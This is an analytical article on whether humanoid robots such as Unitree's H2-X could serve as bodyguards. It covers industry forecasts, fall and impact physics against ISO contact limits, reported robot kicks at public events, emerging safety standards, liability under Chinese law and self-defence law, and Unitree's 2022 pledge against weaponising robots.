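Wang Xingxing's forecasts have changed considerably since August 2025. That month, he expected the "ChatGPT moment" for robots within five years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A year later, he gave a range of two to ten years. At the Hangzhou conference on 22 October 2026, Global Times quoted him as expecting physical AI to break through within "one to two years, or two to three years". He also thought the ChatGPT moment could come as early as 2027.

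观察者网 connects the October optimism with the release of GPT-6. A better general model could well improve a robot's planning, but two months is a short time for Wang to cut his worst-case estimate from ten years to three. The company he runs also benefits when people expect a breakthrough, though that was just as true when he was cautious in August, the day after its shares began trading.

Wang Xingxing's explanation of the problem has changed much less than his timeline. In August he said that robots' movements can go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres. In October he described a mismatch between a model's commands and what a robot does on contact, which comes from errors in both the sensor readings and the movements. He repeated the point at a forum on 5 November, according to 凤凰网's *王兴兴谈物理AI最大瓶颈* (2026). He said there that models already understand, plan and navigate well, and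 that he expected the mismatch to be solved within one to two years.

Small errors of this kind would be serious for a bodyguard. A robot that reaches for an attacker's wrist and misses by 3 cm may close its hand on the blade or on nothing, whereas a factory robot that misses a part can often try again. Unitree is doing early research on a model that would collect its own data, train itself and improve with less human programming, which could help with grasping and assembly. A robot probably couldn't practise safely on real knife attacks, so most of that training would have to take place in simulation or with padded actors.

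A robot that met Wang's threshold for the ChatGPT moment, success at about 80% of tasks, would be a remarkable household helper. It would still be too unreliable to employ as a bodyguard, because it would get about one decision in five wrong.

Wang expects commercial services to adopt robots sooner than homes or factories. Unitree sells robots for performing and greeting visitors, which are commercial services, as patrolling a shopping centre would be. Pang Jianxin, a vice president at UBTech, told Global Times that factories may come first. UBTech sells robots to factories, so each executive favours the market his company already serves.

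People outside the two companies are also divided. Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Zhang that security, inspection, logistics and household services are among the first areas where humanoids could cover their costs. He thinks large events are a good testing ground because the tasks are clearly defined, and that robots should add to what people can do instead of replacing them. MERICS is more sceptical. It concludes that humanoids are still at an early prototype stage, citing UBTech's statement in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker. Speed matters less on a night patrol than on a production line, so this evidence is a stronger argument against using robots as bodyguards than as night watchmen.

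Speakers on two panels at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 gave dates close to Wang's. One panel included people from Tsinghua University, Georgia Tech and robot companies. Several of its speakers expected the ChatGPT moment in two to five years, according to 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. Yao Maoqing, of Unitree's rival AgiBot, estimated that the industry would need about 100 million hours of real-world data to bring the basic success rate on common tasks to 70 or 80%. Ten thousand robots recording for eight hours a day would take about three and a half years to collect that much. Yao's estimate is not disinterested, since AgiBot was one of the event's hosts and Yao also heads a company that co-hosted it.

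At the other panel, company scientists discussed world models, which predict how a physical scene will change when a robot acts. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, they thought current models can't support large-scale commercial use and expected a marked change in 2028. They also agreed that the field has no fair, standard test for such models. Without one, a security company will find it hard to tell whether that change has happened.

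The guarding industry's targets are more modest than the H2-X video and don't include fighting. More than 40 organisations at the Xiamen event agreed to put 10,000 security robots to work within three years, which is one for every 676 guards in China today. Within five years, they want robots to do about a third of basic patrol work. That would take far more robots than the first target, because even if basic patrols take up only a tenth of guards' time, a third of them is the work of about 225,000 people.

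## Injury, safety standards and responsibility when a robot uses force

Unitree advises people to stay 2 to 3 m from the H2-X, and it posted a similar warning with an earlier video of its G1 doing kung fu, as Tangermann reported in *We're Apparently Living in an Anime*. A bodyguard's client can't keep that distance, so the client's safety depends on how the robot stops and how hard it can hit.

### Why switching the robot off can hurt someone

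Most industrial robot arms stand on a fixed base. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. ISO, the international standards body, calls this "actively controlled stability" in a draft safety standard and warns that such a robot could become unstable without power.

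Suppose an H2 loses power while leaning 5° and topples with stiff joints. If its mass were spread evenly along its height L of 1.82 m, it would take about 1.3 seconds to reach the ground, and its head would land at:

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.82) ≈ 7.3 m/s

That is about 26 km/h. If the joints went limp instead, the robot would fold at the knees and land sooner, nearer to its feet. A client standing beside it would have about a second to move out of the way.

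A safer stop would make the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this needs time and a working controller. In 2025 an H1 hanging from a crane in a laboratory began to thrash, brought the crane down and narrowly missed the technicians, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*. The OECD's machine-written summary mentions no injuries and gives no cause. The thrashing fits Liao and colleagues' warning that trained policies can move erratically when something is holding the robot. Cutting the power is the obvious response when a crane is carrying the robot's weight. On an open floor, with a client next to the robot, the operator would have to either let it thrash or cut the power and let it fall.

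Stopping is also harder when the robot is carrying something. The 2025 rules for industrial robots add a "normal stop", which must end the work safely, for instance without dropping a load (IBF Solutions, *The new standards for industrial robots*). A robot holding a car above a casualty would need this kind of stop more than most factory robots do.

### Reported injuries

The best-supported injury report comes from Chengdu, where a humanoid performing in a shopping-mall lobby on 3 February 2026 collided with an elderly spectator, and both fell. The spectator went to hospital, and the organisers halted the show. Witnesses said the spectator had been trying to get out of the robot's way. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* relays this from the South Korean agency Yonhap, which relied on Chinese local media. The article doesn't describe the injuries, and the robot's maker is not public,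 so the accident is not evidence about Unitree in particular. The accident didn't involve a kick, but a guard robot working in a crowded lobby would also encounter people stepping the same way as it does every day.

The kicks by G1 robots are better known, but the evidence for them is mostly short viral clips. In December 2025, a G1 copying the movements of a man in a motion-capture suit kicked him in the groin. According to Notebookcheck, the robot missed a turn but still performed the next kick. The man dropped to his knees, and OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that he was in pain but mentions no lasting injury. He was controlling the robot himself, so the kick was a teleoperation accident rather than the robot's own decision.

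In a more worrying case, a robot in a blue clown wig gave a small child a roundhouse kick in Xinjiang in 2026. da Costa's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* places the incident at a Children's Day performance in Urumqi's botanical garden. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the child was not seriously injured and that the mother complained that staff reacted slowly. Both outlets identify the robot as a G1, while Futurism wrote only that it appeared to be one. Although the outlets were working from the same clip, they also differ on where the kick landed, with Landymore later writing in Futurism that it hit the child's chest rather than the stomach.

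The weakest report is that a G1 lost its balance during a performance, also in 2026, and injured a man's nose. *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China* (Malayil) mentions this in a single sentence, without a place or date.

These reports show that humanoids have hit people at public events and that at least one person needed treatment. As with the reported falls, nobody can calculate a rate from them. None of the cases involves an H2-X, which is probably much heavier than a G1.

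### How a kick compares with the contact limits

In 2016, ISO published limits for robots that share a workspace with people in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, it moved that document's contents into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets out the original values and where they come from.

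The force limits depend on the kind of contact. In clamping, the robot traps part of the body against something, so the person can't move away. In a free impact, the robot hits a person who can move away, and the limit for most parts of the body is twice as high. The chest limit is 140 N in clamping and 280 N in a free impact, and the abdomen limits are 110 N and 220 N.

Nobody has published a measurement of an H2-X's kick, but a simple model gives a rough figure. Treat the body as a spring of stiffness k, hit by a leg with an effective mass m moving at speed v. If the spring absorbs all the leg's kinetic energy, it is compressed by x at the moment the leg stops:

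½mv² = ½kx²

The peak force is kx, which works out as:

F = v × √(m × k)

DGUV gives spring stiffnesses for building test equipment: 25 N/mm for the chest and 10 N/mm for the abdomen. The kick considered earlier had 5 kg of leg moving at 8 m/s. For the chest this gives:

F = 8 × √(5 × 25,000) ≈ 2,800 N

| Body region | Free-impact limit | Estimated kick | Kick as a multiple of the limit | Leg speed that would meet the limit |
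|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 2,800 N | 10 | 0.8 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 1,800 N | 8 | 1.0 m/s |

The leg speed of 8 m/s is an assumption, but it is plausible for Unitree's hardware. The company's "Superman" robot can run at 12.66 m/s, according to Yicai, and a runner's foot has to move backward relative to the body at roughly that speed. At 4 m/s, the force would be half as large, and a kick to the chest would still be five times the limit.

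Treating the body as a spring is a cruder assumption. At 8 m/s, the calculated compression is 11 cm for the chest and 18 cm for the abdomen, far beyond anything the test springs represent. A real body stiffens as it compresses, which would raise the peak force, while padding on the foot or a person already stepping back would lower it. The estimate is good enough to show that a hard kick is well outside the limits, but not to predict an injury.

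A blow can exceed the limit without causing serious harm, because the limits are deliberately cautious. DGUV says the force values come from a review of 180 publications and are set below the level that causes even minor injury. This may be why the child in Urumqi reportedly escaped serious injury from a kick that probably exceeded the adult limit.

The limit for the face is 65 N, and it does not double for a brief impact. DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. An H2-X doing high kicks in a crowd could not meet that condition.

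A robot that kept to these limits would make a poor bodyguard, because the limits are meant to make accidental contact harmless and a bodyguard who intervenes physically uses force deliberately. If the robot held an attacker against a wall by pressing on his chest with 140 N, the force would equal the weight of about 14 kg, which most adults could push away. To stop an 80 kg man running at 5 m/s with no more than 280 N, the robot would have to push for about 1.4 seconds, during which he would travel another 3.6 m.

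### Which rules cover a humanoid guard

ISO 10218-1, the ISO standard for industrial robots, doesn't cover a robot bodyguard because it excludes law enforcement, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ISO justified a new project, ISO 25785-1, on the grounds that no existing standard covered industrial robots that have to balance actively.

| Rule | Latest known status | What it requires | What it leaves uncovered |
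|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Safe stops, a reduced-speed mode of at most 0.25 m/s, contact limits | Law enforcement and places open to the public |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in use, revision in final draft | Safe design of personal and commercial service robots, including for physical contact | Industrial and medical robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Safe design of balancing robots at industrial sites | Public places, and robots that an operator alone steers |
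| China's first six humanoid standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | Common performance levels and tests, slow movement near people | Deliberate blows, as far as published accounts show |
| China's nine mandatory standards | Proposed on 2 December 2026 | Electrical and mechanical safety, data recording, ethics and more | Unknown until the texts exist |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment and a declaration of conformity from the maker | Detailed rules for balancing robots |

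ISO 13482 is the closest fit for a private guard robot. ISO says the revision covers service robots in personal and commercial use and centers its requirements on physical contact between robots and people. The published summary doesn't mention robots that intentionally strike people. An earlier draft, ISO (2024), set no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people, so it would have offered little guidance on the child-rescue scene in the video.

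ISO 25785-1 deals directly with the balance problem, but only in workplaces that keep the public out. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. If Unitree steered the H2-X by remote control, the standard would not cover it even in a factory.

China's first national standards for humanoids are further along. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) includes an interview with E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control part. The best-known figure is a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half strolling pace. The newspaper calls this a safety "red line", but JRJ's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) reports that the motion-control standard is voluntary.

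Limiting speed alone isn't enough, because even half a metre a second may be too fast for a heavy robot. If a rigid 70 kg robot walked chest-first into an 80 kg person at that speed, the effective mass in the spring formula would be 70 × 80 ÷ 150 ≈ 37 kg, and the peak force on the chest would be about 480 N, well over the 280 N limit. A real robot's joints give a little, so this figure is pessimistic.

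Most of the other requirements concern performance. For example, a robot should grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. E describes such figures as minimum standards. They would do more to help a warehouse compare suppliers than to protect a person the robot is guarding.

The mandatory standards could matter more, but they are at a very early stage. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the industry ministry (MIIT) asks for comments by 9 December on the plan to draw them up. The ethics standard has attracted the most attention. According to Xinhua, it would require robots to keep telling people that they are robots, and each machine to have a unique code that nobody can alter. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, says the code is for tracing an ethics incident to whoever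 is responsible. She lists home care, elderly care, childcare and public services as the standard's targets, but not security.

Unitree is helping to draft the ethics standard, according to Stan, and 环球时报 reported in February that Wang Xingxing is a deputy chair of the ministry's committee on humanoid standards. It makes sense to include manufacturers because they know the machines best, but they also have a reason to avoid a strict limit on the force of a blow, so it is worth watching whether the mechanical safety standard includes one.

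The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, makes the manufacturer responsible for assessing and reducing risks before sale. It also requires an outside body to check safety functions that use machine learning and keep changing their behaviour, though this may not apply to a control policy that stops learning before the robot ships. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but these are missing for legged robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) cites a September guide that examined five relevant ISO texts and found that none had been published.

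*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while comparatively few covered standards, security against hackers or social questions.

### Who answers for a blow

A robot can't pay damages or go to prison, so a person or company has to be held responsible. Article 1202 of China's Civil Code makes a producer liable for harm from a defective product. Article 1165 makes people liable for harm they cause through fault, which could apply to a robot's owner or operator. Article 1198 makes the managers of shopping malls and other public venues, and the organisers of public events, liable if they neglect their duty to keep people safe. Da Costa's conclusion that organisers and manufacturers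 are the likely targets for liability fits Chinese law fairly well, but it leaves out the operator.

Responsibility depends heavily on how the robot was controlled. If an operator steered the kick, the case resembles one about a careless crane driver. If the robot was running a stored routine, as at many stage shows, the obvious question is who let a child stand within reach. If the robot chose its own target, nobody decided on that blow, and a court would have to examine earlier decisions by the maker who trained the software and the owner who put the robot to work.

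The unique code in the Chinese proposal would identify the robot, but not who or what ordered the kick. Only the robot's logs could show that. One of the nine proposed standards covers data recording, and it could be more useful for a guard robot than the one on ethics.

Unitree's distance warning would help the company in some of these cases. An organiser who read it and still seated spectators 1 m from a robot would alone be to blame. But the warning would be a weak defence for a robot sold as a bodyguard, because the customer can't follow it while using the robot as advertised. Under the ISO standards, makers should allow even for misuse that they can reasonably foresee, and standing next to a bodyguard robot is normal use.

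### Self-defence without a defender

A human bodyguard who injures an attacker can plead self-defence, which also covers the defence of others. Article 20 of China's Criminal Law protects a person who uses force to stop an unlawful attack that is under way, unless the force clearly exceeds what is necessary and causes serious harm. The law allows more force against murder, robbery and other grave violence. In England and Wales, under section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, the force must have been reasonable in the circumstances as the defendant honestly believed them to be. In a civil claim for damages, the belief must also be reasonable.

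These tests fit a robot badly. Suppose it kicks a man who was running up with an umbrella. A human guard who honestly mistook the umbrella for a knife might be acquitted in England, because the court would judge him on the facts as he saw them. The robot had only a number from an image classifier, and if its owner was asleep or looking away, nobody held the mistaken belief that would excuse the kick.

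Section 76 also makes allowance for the fact that a person under attack can't measure the necessary force exactly. The same allowance probably shouldn't apply to the engineer who set the robot's threshold for kicking, perhaps months earlier, with time to calculate. A robot also has no life of its own to protect, so it could step in front of a knife where a human guard might have to strike first.

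One reply is that the law can judge the person who deploys the robot, as courts have done with much simpler devices. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The shot badly wounded a trespasser's leg. The owners could not use a machine to inflict force they would have had no right to use in person.

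That reasoning applies fairly well to a robot. A court could ask what the owner knew about the robot's error rate, where he put it and which responses he switched on. In the earlier example of people running at a client, about 99 of every 100 alarms could be false. An owner who knew this and still let the robot kick in response to every alarm could hardly claim he reasonably believed that each target was an attacker.

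Unlike a shotgun wired to a door, which fires at anyone, a robot can shout first, wait and hold back if the person stops. A careful owner of a well-tested robot would therefore have a much better defence than the Brineys had. But most owners couldn't run the thousands of trials needed to test a robot, so they would have to rely on the maker's figures. If those were wrong or missing, the maker should bear much of the blame.

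### The 2022 pledge against weaponised robots

In October 2022, Unitree and five other robotics organisations pledged in an open letter not to add weapons to general-purpose robots, after videos had spread of guns strapped to legged robots. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the text and names Unitree as a co-writer, along with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) also lists Unitree as a co-writer and signatory.

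The signatories promised not to weaponise their robots or the software that enables advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They also agreed to review customers' intended uses where possible and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They exempted existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, but that exemption wouldn't cover a private bodyguard.

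The letter doesn't define "weapon". It mostly refers to "adding weapons" and the "attachment of weaponry", which suggests a gun, a blade or perhaps a baton. A bare metal foot is not a weapon on that reading, and the H2-X video doesn't break the promise. But the letter also mentions software, so it could be read more broadly to mean that training a control policy to hit people weaponises the robot, even with nothing attached. The signatories also worried about people using robots to "threaten, harm, or intimidate others", and a robot that scares off an attacker with a knife is intimidating someone, even if doing so is justified.

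The narrow reading is the more natural one, so accusing Unitree of breaking its word would be unfair. But the company's marketing fits poorly with the letter's purpose. On its G1 page, Unitree advertises straight punches, hooks and front kicks, and describes the robot getting up after a heavy blow to strike back. On the same page, it calls the G1 a "civilian robot" and asks users not to make dangerous modifications. Boxing between two robots is fairly harmless, but the H2-X video shows similar skills in scenes with human attackers.

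If the H2-X ever goes on sale, Unitree's promise to review customers' uses will be the more practical test of its pledge. Using the robot to patrol and raise the alarm would not conflict with the pledge. But if a security firm asked for software that makes the robot kick intruders, Unitree would have to decide whether the pledge covers an unarmed robot, and the letter gives no outside body the power to make that decision.
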